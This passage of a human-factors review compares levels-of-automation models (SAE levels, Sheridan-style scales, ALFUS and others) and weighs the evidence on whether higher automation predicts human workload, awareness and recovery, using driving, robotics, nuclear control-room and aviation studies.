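SAE's (2021) chart of example features lists lane centring on its own as Level 1. Continuous haptic guidance also acts on the steering all the time, so Level 1 is the nearest fit, but the driver still does much of the steering. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) name haptic shared control as a kind of collaboration that the SAE levels don't cover adequately. Guidance that pushes only when the car strays would be at Level 0, because J3016 excludes momentary interventions. Both kinds of guidance prevented large errors in the experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues, yet they would belong to different levels.

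When the motorway car keeps its gap behind the truck, the computer chooses how hard to brake and then brakes. This partly fits level 7 on the ten-level scale, because the driver feels the car brake, but the driver can also overrule it with a pedal, and level 7 gives the person no veto. Level 6 fits no better, because it requires the computer to warn the person in plenty of time. Researchers also disagree about whether keeping a gap is operational or tactical.

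The taxi's level on the ten-level scale depends partly on who counts as the person. The taxi is at level 7 for a passenger whose screen shows every lane change, and at level 8 for remote staff who find out only by asking.

The level also depends on the type of request, which can vary for the same taxi within an afternoon. If the taxi proposes to cross the line around a parked van and waits for permission, that is level 5. If the assistant draws the path, the person has made the decision and the computer only carries it out, which is level 1. If the request is to identify whether an object is an empty bag, the assistant supplies analysis, for which the scale has no level.

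It is also doubtful that this arrangement counts as supervisory control. The taxi's passenger sets the goal and the assistant helps when asked, but neither has to monitor the taxi.

### Alike on one model, different on another

The two cars are at different SAE levels only because their pedals are operated differently. Their steering is classified the same way in four other rows of the table.

The haptic car and the seabed arm have little in common on most models, since the driver feels the motor's force at once and the arm's operator waits ten seconds or more for a picture. On the surgical scale that Lee and colleagues use, though, remote control and haptic guidance are both Level 1, because the person controls the movement continuously. By that test, the driver's steering and the operator's guiding of the robot's hand would both be Level 1. However, Lee and colleagues rate each robot by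 its highest capability, so the stored program for turning the handle would raise the arm to Level 2.

The taxi and the arm can both be at level 7 on the ten-level scale, the taxi when it changes lanes and the arm when it stops turning. But they are far apart on the independence axis of ALFUS, which takes into account how much of the time the machine occupies a person. If the taxi sends the assistant 20 questions in a ten-hour day and each takes 30 seconds to answer, it occupies the assistant for 1.7% of the day. If the operator spends ten minutes guiding the arm to the valve and the computer then turns the handle in five seconds, the arm occupies the operator for 99% of the job.

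### Why no formula converts one scale into another

No formula can convert between SAE levels and Endsley and Kaber's scale, because a level on one can match more than one level on the other. SAE Level 1 corresponds to at least two levels on Endsley and Kaber's scale, since adaptive cruise control alone is batch processing (3) and haptic guidance is action support (2). In the other direction, steering at action support occurs in both the haptic car, at SAE Level 1, and the motorway car, at Level 2.

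Even a complete record of who steered, who watched the road and who dealt with failures would not quite settle the SAE level, because the level depends on what the maker intended. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the levels, emphasises this point in J3016.

Systems at the same level can also differ in ways the level isn't meant to describe. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of two Level 4 vehicles, only one of which can drive at night. A third might drive throughout a city but be a single research vehicle with safety arrangements that wouldn't work for a fleet. The paper therefore classifies systems by operating conditions and technology readiness as well as level. Wiggerich finds that Level 2 systems also differ in how much of the detecting and responding they do, and proposes separate categories for assessing them.

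### Five ways in which the models differ

| Model | What it classifies | Dimensions | Ordered? | Change over time | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-level scale | One decision | Options, choice, action, approval and reporting, in one number | Yes | A new level for each decision | Engineering and research |
| Four stages | One function | Stage and level | Partly | A series of profiles | Engineering |
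| Endsley and Kaber | A task | Who monitors, generates, selects and implements | Yes, with doubtful steps | A series of levels | Research |
| SAE levels | A feature in use | Motion control, detection and response, fallback and conditions, in one number | Officially no, in practice yes | Only when features switch on or off | Engineering and law |
| Beer, Fisk and Rogers | A robot doing a task | Who senses, plans and acts | Yes, with doubtful top levels | A series of levels | Robot design and research |
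| Control abstraction | An operator's input | Detail of the command | Yes | Yes, the level describes the current state | Design of controls |
| Task layers | Part of a task | Time scale and scope | By scope, not by amount of automation | The layers stay the same while the agents change | Research, training and software design |
| Four-layer framework | Cooperation between person and machine | Layer, and perception, cognition or response | No | Yes, separately on each layer | Engineering and research |
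| Shared, traded and supervisory control | An arrangement between agents | Who acts when, and the person's role | No | Yes, trading is itself a change | Engineering and research |

The first column explains many apparent contradictions. The arm is at level 7 for one decision and level 1 for another, so anyone quoting a level should say what it applies to.

Kim and colleagues find that people still read the SAE levels as a ranking. They suggest replacing the numbers with names, such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. Readers would not be tempted to do arithmetic with names, but they would probably still rank these four.

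A model can serve one group of users well and another badly. Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop with seven experts from universities, industry and government, and looked at how companies describe their products. Carmakers use levels in advertising and when setting broad goals for a new model, then switch to the names of specific features during development. Regulators make a similar switch when they write detailed requirements. The levels don't appear in the owner's manuals the researchers examined, including those for Autopilot and Super Cruise. Seven volunteers can't represent the whole industry, but anyone can check the manuals, and the absence of the levels there suggests that they are of little help in telling a driver what to do.

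PAVE, which educates the public about automated vehicles, offers the modes in *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* for public discussion and assumes that engineers will use the SAE levels.

### Attempts to join the models

In their 2024 paper on going beyond levels, Flemisch and colleagues explain how the models depend on one another but don't merge them. Functions are the things a machine can do. A set of functions makes a certain level possible, and a level makes certain modes possible. Layers show which part of the task a mode concerns. Patterns are reusable solutions to recurring problems, such as how a person and a machine hand over control.

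In the motorway car, the functions are keeping a gap and centring the car in its lane, which together make Level 2 possible. Pausing lane centring when the driver indicates is a pattern for moving between modes. If the driver can switch each function on and off independently, the car has four modes and 12 possible changes between them. A third such function would give eight modes and 56 changes. This growth is why Flemisch and colleagues advise designers not to turn every technically possible level into a mode.

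Their account also covers modes that a level can't identify. A car making an emergency stop on the shoulder is still highly automated, as it was a minute earlier, but the person needs to know that something has gone wrong. But the paper doesn't give a rule for deriving modes from levels or test whether designers who use all five concepts produce cars that drivers understand better.

*A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) adds the relationship between machines, a dimension that the other models mostly lack. Individual vehicles pursue their own goals alone. Cooperative vehicles have separate goals but help each other, for example by agreeing which crosses a narrow bridge first. Collaborative vehicles share a goal, like a digger and a truck moving gravel.

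These three types contain nine classes. The digger and truck are "coordinated" if the truck signals that it is full. They are "choreographed" if each follows its own rule without signalling, such as the truck leaving at a certain weight. They are "orchestrated" if one system directs both. A centrally directed fleet of taxis is also orchestrated, which a taxi's SAE level doesn't indicate. Some cases still fit two types. For example, a line of trucks driving close together is collaborative if the trucks belong to one fleet with one destination, and cooperative if they met on the motorway.

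Warg and colleagues divide the person's role into four categories: manual operation, assisted operation, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. These also cover work other than driving, such as moving a digger's boom, so they can be extended to the seabed arm. But a Level 3 car falls between the last two, because its user doesn't monitor but must still be ready to take over. The taxi is also hard to classify, because unsupervised automation requires no human intervention, and the taxi needs an answer to get past the van, though not to remain safe. Mobileye's "no driver" category fits the taxi better, since it allows remote staff to resolve situations that don't affect safety. Warg and colleagues published their taxonomy as a first version for comment and left operating conditions and mixed traffic for later.

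### Counting what drivers need

Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018), of Delft University of Technology, tried to quantify the SAE levels in *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*. Using Rasmussen's three types of behaviour, they counted the skills, rules and knowledge-based behaviours that a newly licensed European driver needs at each level. They took the skills from driving-test requirements, the rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and the knowledge-based behaviours from advanced driving courses.

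| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 128 | 114–127 | 114 | 43 |
| Rules | 254 | 250–255 | 250 | 66–69 |
| Knowledge-based behaviours | 64 | 64–80 | 80 | 33 |

The total hardly changes between Level 0 (446) and Level 2 (444), because supervising the system adds 16 knowledge-based behaviours while the system takes over 14 skills and four rules. It then falls by about two-thirds at Level 3, so the steps between SAE levels are very unequal by this measure. Level 3 also poses a problem, because the person needs about 145 of these behaviours while the system drives but may need all 446 after a request to take over, including skills they haven't used for months.

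The numbers are less reliable than they look. Heikoop and Hagenzieker gave every item the same weight, so checking the oil counts as much as steering. They describe the knowledge-based figure for Level 3 as guesswork, and their range for skills at Level 4 is 0 to 40. They didn't test the framework on drivers. The framework also has no obvious place for haptic guidance, which helps the driver steer but doesn't remove the need for steering skill.

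### Roles that change during a trip

*Toward AI standardization* argues that one fixed class misrepresents a trip in which the driver uses a Level 3 system on the motorway and drives manually in town. It proposes three roles for the machine. An Advisor gives information and has no control. A Co-Pilot shares control, and the driver can override it. A Guardian takes full control to prevent a crash and can override the driver. If a driver ignores repeated warnings, the machine might change from Advisor to Co-Pilot, and then to Guardian if a collision is imminent.

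The paper calls the roles non-hierarchical, although this sequence plainly escalates. All three roles can occur at every SAE level, so again there is no conversion between roles and levels. The motorway car and the haptic car both have a Co-Pilot. The taxi fits less well because the machine drives and the remote assistant advises it, which reverses the usual roles.

In an online survey about e-scooters, 473 people rated the three roles on usefulness and satisfaction, and the ratings did not differ significantly between roles. The survey measured what people liked when they read about the roles, so it can't establish whether riders would recognise a change of role in time to respond. The framework hasn't yet been tested in a simulator or on the road.

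### Do different people assign the same level?

Levels are useful for comparing systems only if different people would assign the same system the same level. The best test would have independent raters classify the same cars or robots from the same descriptions. The closest available measurement is from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), which covers office and other work tasks. In that study, 52 AI experts rated how far AI could automate tasks and how much human agency each task would need. At least two experts rated each task.

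The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.539 for automation and 0.511 for human agency, so the experts disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Experts might agree more when classifying cars, since J3016 defines its levels in much more detail, but those levels also depend on the maker's intention, which a rater may not know.

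Work on medical systems points to two further difficulties, the first of which is missing information. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* applied Sheridan's scale to 43 studies, but its reviewers could assign a level in only 24. Kim and colleagues cite a similar finding by Parker and others in research on driving, where inconsistent descriptions can prevent even researchers from identifying a system's level.

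The second difficulty is that researchers change the definitions. *In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System* reports trials of a robot that inserts a colonoscope into a training model. The team classed a trial as Level 4 if the robot finished by itself and as Level 3 if a person had to help it past a difficult spot. They acknowledged that this differs from the original definition of Level 3, in which a person approves or selects the robot's strategy. Under their version, the level depends on the outcome of the trial and can't be known until the trial is over. Lee and colleagues reported no measure of agreement between raters for their surgical robots.

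Ordinary users seem to distinguish fewer classes than the standard does. In *Levels of driving automation from a user's perspective* (2020), 247 people rated how automated 20 driving functions were on a scale from 1 to 7. A statistical analysis put ratings that rose and fell together into the same group, which produced three groups. In *Constructing a mental model of automation levels*, 25 people sorted cards about driving automation according to their own understanding, and three levels emerged. The agreement between the two methods makes the result more convincing, although correlated ratings aren't necessarily levels in people's minds. Euro NCAP, which tests car safety for European buyers, also uses three categories: assisted, automated and autonomous driving.

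## Do higher levels predict how people perform?

A scale of automation would be more useful to designers if it also predicted how people perform at each level. The usual prediction is that more automation improves routine work and lowers workload as long as the machine works. When the machine fails, people who had more automation should recover worse, because they were less aware of what was happening. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

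If the robot's hand slips off the valve handle on the seabed, an operator who guided the hand there in short moves has a fairly good idea of where it is, but one who only gave the order to close the valve has to work that out from a picture at least nine seconds old.

To test whether harm grows with each step up a scale, researchers need to compare at least two automated versions of the same task that differ in degree of automation, the ordering that combines stages and levels. An experiment that compares one product with manual control can show only whether that product helps or harms.

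### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry about recovery goes back to *Ironies of automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about people who run industrial plants. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable. But they leave operators with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which tends to include the hardest situations.

Bainbridge gave several reasons why operators then struggle. People who rarely control a plant by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Someone who has only been watching the plant must also build up a picture of its current state, which someone controlling it would already have. Like Fitts and colleagues, Bainbridge considered people poor monitors. Ironically, the most reliable systems may need the most operator training because they give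 people the least practice.

A person can lose track of a process within minutes but loses the skill of controlling it over months or years. Most experiments on degrees of automation use students who have just learned the task, so these experiments can measure lost awareness but not lost skill.

### Ranking 18 experiments

Wickens and colleagues tested the prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 experiments on tasks such as flying, air traffic control and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

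The researchers gave manual control rank 0 and the automated versions ranks 1, 2 and so on. They also ranked the versions by how well people performed with them, counting two versions as tied unless the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, and then averaged the results.

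| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Main task, after the automation breaks down | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Side task, automation working | 8 | .291 | .042 |
| Side task, after the automation breaks down | 3 | 0 | – |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

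All the averages are in the predicted direction except the one for side tasks after a breakdown. (Better performance on a side task suggests a lower workload, because the person has attention to spare.) The p-values give the chance of a result at least this strong if automation had no effect. They come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double them, and only the benefit for routine work on the main task, the most secure result, would stay below the usual limit of .05.

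Results also varied between experiments. As automation increased, rated workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and didn't change significantly in four. Situation awareness fell in five, rose in two and didn't change in four. Workload and awareness both rose in Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment.

The measure of awareness also combined direct questions about the situation with signs of poor awareness, such as following the automation's wrong advice. Those signs are themselves failures of performance, so the measure can't fully separate awareness from performance.

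### What a ranking leaves out

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is, so the researchers used ranks to avoid leaving out many of the experiments. The correlations therefore show how consistently performance changed, but not by how much.

Suppose an experiment compares manual control with a low and a high degree of automation. If both automated versions beat manual control but don't differ significantly from each other, two of the three pairs are in the predicted order and one is a tie, so tau is 2 / √(3 × 2) = .816. Tau is also .816 if only the high degree beats the other two. In the first case, some automation helps but adding more doesn't, while in the second only the high degree helps. A designer choosing between the low and high versions would need to know which case applies, and tau doesn't distinguish them.

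Counting non-significant differences as ties also makes small experiments more likely to score 0. If people take 20 seconds longer to recover with more automation, a study of ten people may miss the difference and score 0, while a study of 200 might detect a difference of one second and score the full −1.

Designers need to know the sizes of these effects to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile. For example, suppose a job takes 10 minutes with low automation and 6 with high automation, and a failure adds 5 minutes with low automation and 60 with high automation. If a fraction p of jobs have a failure, the average times are 10 + 5p and 6 + 60p minutes. High automation is faster on average as long as p is below 4/55, or about 7%. If a failure with high automation added 600 minutes instead of 60, the limit would fall to about 0.7%, although the ranks would stay the same, with high automation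 faster in jobs without a failure and slower in jobs with one.

The ranks also apply only within each experiment. Rank 2 might be a diagnostic display in one and an autopilot in another, so the meta-analysis can't be used to predict how people will perform at, say, level 6 of the ten-level scale. The meta-analysis also doesn't cover pairs of systems that the definition of degree of automation leaves unranked, because none of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

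### From analysing to selecting

The researchers then looked for a point on the scale where the trade-off gets worse. They picked out six experiments that compared automation for gathering and analysing information with automation that also selects actions. In these six, the average correlation was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown, both stronger than in the full set.

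Their explanation is that choosing an action keeps a person's knowledge of the situation up to date. For example, a doctor who picks a treatment after reading a computer's diagnosis has to think about the patient, while one who receives a recommended treatment can accept it without doing so. The researchers concluded that people should keep some part in selecting and carrying out actions if recovery after a failure is a serious concern.

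This is more useful than a general warning about automation, because it shows designers where to be careful. But the evidence is weak. Only two of the six experiments measured performance on the main task after a breakdown, and the −.90 is based on those two alone. The researchers also chose this boundary after seeing the data, so it is a good hypothesis for a new experiment rather than an established result.

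They found no support for the simpler advice that a medium amount of automation is best. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some risk along with its benefit.

### A robotic arm that fails

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) varied the stage at which automation helped people operate a simulated robotic arm for use in space. The 36 participants acted as payload specialists, astronauts who operate particular equipment, and moved the arm to target positions. One kind of automation recommended camera views, and another controlled the arm's path.

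With reliable automation, each move to a later stage improved performance and lowered workload. But people with later-stage automation did much worse in trials where either the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to complacency. They recommend a medium stage, which helps with routine work but leaves people better able to handle a failure.

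This experiment is well suited to testing the scale because the task stayed the same while the automation changed in steps. However, it doesn't add to the evidence from the meta-analysis, which already included it among its 18 experiments. Its recommendation of a medium stage also depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm a failure would do. A robotic arm that moves cargo near a crewed spacecraft justifies more caution than one that sorts parcels.

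### Do the results apply to professionals?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the evidence comes from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. Two of these tested military personnel, in one case on a task outside their expertise. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots doing work they knew.

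The four results form no clear pattern. More automation improved the pilots' routine performance but had no significant effect on any measure for the controllers. One of the military experiments found worse routine performance with more automation, and the other found no effect. The meta-analysis found that expertise made no difference, but four experiments are too few to settle the question.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that degrees of automation may predict performance in simple work, but they object to extending this to complex workplaces, where many automatic systems act at once and people have years of training. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they report their own test, which used licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room.

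Eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of a task. Each crew used a manual version and three increasingly automated versions. They tested the valves that relieve pressure in the plant, and one valve stuck open. The best response was to close the block valve behind it. The same fault then caused trouble again during a disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown.

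More automation didn't significantly change the crews' workload or how well they handled the fault. Contrary to the prediction, it increased their situation awareness. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores that remained after allowing for differences between crews, which is a fairly large effect.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

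- The valve failed, but the procedure system didn't. Automation that helps people deal with faults may well improve their response to a fault elsewhere.
- The awareness measure asked operators how important various plant readings were. Knowing that a valve's position matters is different from knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved with more automation, as the prediction says they should.
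- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in performance.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't test the trade-off between normal operation and failure.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the stuck valve also stopped the automated procedure. The plant no longer met the conditions for the next step. To an operator, automation that can't continue has failed, even if its software is working as designed. Many real failures are like this. But the experiment didn't test the more dangerous case, in which the system keeps going and gives wrong instructions.

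The objection about sample size is stronger. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Smaller effects could still matter in a nuclear plant. The study did detect a difference in awareness, so the small sample doesn't account for that result, but the result depends on the disputed measure. The operators answered the questions at the end of each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong.

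Two other features of the experiment could have hidden a trade-off. Each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so the later ones can't have been a complete surprise, though crews still varied widely in whether and when they thought of closing the block valve. The display may also have shown the automation's actions clearly enough for the operators to keep up. Slides on NASA's site repeat the prediction and add that such transparency can reduce the predicted problems.

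In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections and kept their sceptical conclusion about complex work. Their experiment is reasonable evidence that more automation doesn't always reduce awareness. It can't establish that recovery is unaffected, because finding no difference among eight crews is weak evidence that none exists.

Accident reports give the other side limited support. Wickens and colleagues note that aviation reports often cite loss of awareness as a possible cause, as with the Boeing 747 whose autopilot hid a failing engine. Such reports show that the problem can affect experts outside the laboratory. They don't show whether the risk rises with each degree of automation, because they don't record how often crews with the same automation noticed a fault in time.

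### Refine the levels or drop them

David Kaber, who developed one of the ten-level scales with Endsley, agrees that individual experiments have produced inconsistent results. To address this, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) calls for accounts of how people respond to different levels, which designers could then use to make frameworks more detailed. Kaber had previously tried adding such detail to the SAE levels.

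Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber also defends the levels as handy and as the best guidance that human factors researchers can currently offer. They reply that a model with poor predictions isn't handy, and that researchers can reject it before they have a replacement. They also doubt that anyone will ever collect enough data. Every added detail multiplies the combinations to test. Four stages with three levels each give 81 profiles, and the same four stages with ten levels each give 10,000.

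In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that either simplifying or elaborating the model could answer some of Kaber's concerns. The NASA slides simplify it by reducing the four stages to two: working out what is going on and deciding what to do about it. The division between these two stages is the boundary from the meta-analysis.

Simplifying is probably better. Researchers could work with professionals in several industries to test a claim about one boundary, but they could never do this for thousands of profiles. If the claim failed, they would also have a clearer reason to drop it.

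### Drivers at Level 2

Driving research has far more participants than nuclear power research, but most driving studies compare only one level of automation with manual driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies of Level 2 systems, with 1,482 participants. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

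This meta-analysis pooled effect sizes, unlike the one of 18 experiments. The table shows the differences between Level 2 and manual driving in standard deviations, and a positive number means the measure was higher at Level 2. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Difference at Level 2 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
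| Workload, as drivers rated it | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload, from heart rate, brain activity and similar signs | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload, mostly from speed of response to a signal | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away from the road and other relevant areas | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side activities, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side activities, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
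| Side activities, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Overall workload hardly differed, although the car did much more of the driving. A likely reason is that Level 2 replaces steering and pedal work with supervision. This is consistent with Heikoop and Hagenzieker's count of what drivers need, which barely changes between Levels 0 and 2.

Measures of workload don't agree. Drivers tended to rate Level 2 as slightly easier than manual driving, but with Level 2 they responded slightly more slowly to a light, sound or vibration, which researchers usually take as a sign of higher workload. Vasta and Biondi point out that a slow response can also mean a driver has too little to do and has stopped paying attention. When drivers had a side task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding, with a difference of 0.58.

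The increase in looking away is the best-supported result. It appeared both in simulators and on real roads and, unlike the results for workload and side activities, showed no sign that journals had left out studies with weaker results. A driver who looks at a screen for two seconds at 120 km/h travels 67 metres without seeing the road and could miss a loose tyre.

The overall increase in side activities is less certain than it looks because it came mainly from three groups of drivers in simulators, where a crash has no consequences. The seven groups on real roads showed no significant increase.

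Longer studies on real roads have found patterns that an average or a short test with a new user could miss. In one, researchers followed 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road and were more likely to browse on their phones, although their use of visual side tasks as a whole didn't increase. In another, ten drivers handled their phones more at Level 2, but only in the later part of the drive.

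These results can't show how attention changes from one SAE level to the next, because they include only Level 2 and manual driving. They also combine systems that require hands on the wheel with systems that don't, so a large effect might come from one of these designs rather than from Level 2 itself.

### Adding a third step

The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) compared manual driving, adaptive cruise control and "highly automated driving", its term for any system that controlled both speed and steering.

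| | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, as drivers rated it (0–100%) | 43.5% | 38.6% | 22.7% |
| Tasks completed on a display in the car (manual = 100%) | 100% | 112% | 261% |

Both measures change in the predicted direction, but the steps are very unequal. Adding cruise control lowered rated workload by about 5 points, and automating the steering as well lowered it by about 16 more. De Winter and colleagues explain that drivers have to look at the road every few seconds while steering but can look elsewhere for longer when the car steers itself.

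Vasta and Biondi found that workload stayed flat at Level 2 instead of dropping, but the two reviews covered different systems. The 2014 category also included cars whose drivers didn't have to watch the road, and its workload figures came only from drivers' ratings. Together, the reviews suggest that workload falls sharply when the driver no longer has to supervise, rather than when the car starts to steer. A direct test would put the same drivers in the same car at both levels.

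Situation awareness depended on what drivers did with their spare attention. Both kinds of automation could improve awareness compared with manual driving when researchers asked drivers to look for objects around the car, or gave them a reason to. Automation made awareness worse when drivers did something unrelated to driving. The same amount of automation can therefore have opposite effects, and we can't predict which from a scale based only on what the machine does.

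### Takeover times and crashes

Takeover time is how long a driver needs to resume control after a warning or a failure. It depends heavily on the situation, so it is a worse measure of recovery than it seems. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, and later when they were holding a device such as a phone or doing a visual task.

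A slow takeover is therefore not always a poor one. Suppose one car gives its driver 5 seconds' warning and the driver takes over in 2, while another gives 20 seconds and the driver takes 6. The second driver took three times as long but had 14 seconds to spare instead of 3. If the first car is at Level 2 and the second at Level 3, takeover times alone would make Level 3 look worse, even though the difference may come only from the longer warning. Comparing levels fairly would require the same fault, warning and side task at each one.

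Crash data come from real traffic. Vasta and Biondi cite preliminary data from US safety agencies that suggest drivers may disengage from driving more often with Level 2 systems. But drivers also use these systems on different roads from most manual driving, so crash rates with and without them are hard to compare. Suppose cars of one model crash once per million kilometres with the system on and twice with it off. If drivers use the system mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer, the system may not have prevented any crashes.

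Crash counts also leave out the failures that drivers correct. If a system makes 1,000 dangerous errors and drivers catch 990, at most ten appear in the crash records. If another system makes 20 dangerous errors and drivers catch ten, the records look the same, even though its drivers missed half the errors instead of 1%. To find out whether recovery gets worse at higher levels, researchers need records of the errors drivers caught as well as those that ended in a crash.

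## Why one level cannot describe a whole task

Levels of automation are poor predictors of how people perform in complex work. This may be because researchers have too little data or because the idea of a level is faulty. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the idea is faulty, and they quote a 1963 warning about dividing functions between people and machines, which says that a science that makes no progress despite hard work is probably using the wrong concepts.

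Giving a whole human-machine system one level requires five assumptions:

- Designers can move work from a person to a machine without changing the work.
- The person deals with one automation, not several acting at once.
- The possible divisions of work form a ladder.
- Each division lasts long enough to deserve a name.
- What each side can do, may do, actually does and answers for all move together.

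### Work changes when a machine takes part of it

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that a machine that takes over part of a job changes the rest, because people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They therefore reject the Fitts list's view of a job as separate tasks that designers can assign to whichever side, human or machine, does each one better. Counting who does what misses how the job changes, so designers should ask how to make people and machines work well together.

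Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, imagines a coffee maker on a timer. Someone who sets it and goes to bed has no further work. Someone who has to supervise it overnight takes on tasks that aren't part of making coffee by hand. They must learn the sequence of states the machine goes through, know when each should end, and wake up to check.

The computer turns the valve handle on the seabed, a five-second task that the operator would otherwise do. But the operator now has to judge whether a rise in resistance means that the valve is closed or jammed. The level of automation for turning the handle doesn't include this new task.

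Buyers of automation can make the same mistake. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) describes a belief that automation reduces the need for staff and training, although operators take on the extra tasks of monitoring and coordinating it. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, from the MIT AgeLab, lists fighting boredom and keeping up manual driving skills among the new demands on drivers.

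*Function allocation myths, process and emerging methods* points out that designers still need to allocate functions whenever full automation is unnecessary or impossible. They can also repeat the allocation after listing the new tasks, much as Parasuraman and colleagues' procedure repeats its checks on workload and awareness. This is a good defence of allocating functions, but Dekker and Woods's point still holds, because the second list of tasks differs from the first.

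### Several automations at once

According to Lundberg and Johansson, older models seem to assume a single automated system with one level of automation, whereas today's operators may work with several systems that don't communicate. In air traffic control, for example, a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft adds a window to the controller's display but leaves the existing information in place. When time is short, the controller has to choose which source to consult.

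Suppose an operator supervises three systems, each at level 6 on the ten-level scale. Each system announces its next action and allows 20 seconds for a veto, and the operator needs 15 seconds to judge an announcement. The operator can check every action if the announcements come one by one. If all three come together, the operator finishes judging the first after 15 seconds and the second after 30, which is too late. Two of the three actions therefore go ahead without a proper check, as they would at level 7.

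Jamieson and Skraaning consider giving each automation its own level, but warn that researchers could then end up describing one unique situation after another instead of making general predictions. In the example, placing all three automations at level six is accurate but doesn't reveal the problem, which comes from the timing.

Jamieson and Skraaning faced related questions when they helped plan highly automated nuclear plants. Should operators deal with many separate automated agents, or with one agent that represents them all? Should one crew member communicate with it, or the whole crew? They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation.

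### Airlines and drilling engineers give up the ladder

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the US aviation regulator, reported on how crews used automated systems to manage an aircraft's path. It found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of automation levels in a simple hierarchy. After using these definitions in training and on flights, the airlines concluded that they "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist" (quoted in Jamieson and Skraaning).

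Pilots can select an aircraft's main automation features independently. The autopilot steers, the autothrottle controls engine thrust, the flight director shows the pilot how to steer, and the flight management system calculates the route. If each can be on or off, there are 16 combinations. A scale of levels that adds one feature at a time covers only five of them.

One combination clearly has more automation than another if it includes all of the other's features and at least one more. This criterion ranks 65 of the 120 possible pairs and leaves 55 unranked. For example, an aircraft with only the autopilot on is neither above nor below one with only the autothrottle on. A pilot told to "go down one level if you are unsure" wouldn't know which feature to switch off.

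The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. SKYbrary's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* summarises the group's advice that policy should centre on the flight path and treat automated systems as tools for managing it. An FAA advisory committee later unanimously adopted further recommendations on such policies in ACT ARC's *Recommendation 16-10*.

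FAA engineers don't use levels of automation to approve aircraft designs, because such categories would hide the details they need. Kaliardos (2022) explains in *Enough Fluff* that specialists examine potentially hundreds of functions, along with how each works and what it requires of the crew.

The drilling industry reached a similar view without adopting levels first. At a 2014 workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger presented the scales of Sheridan and Verplank and of Endsley and Kaber. A technical group on drilling automation had been reviewing the idea of levels over its previous five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone was finding it useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the audience, asked for confirmation, and Chapman replied that the idea was an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" when designing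 drilling automation.

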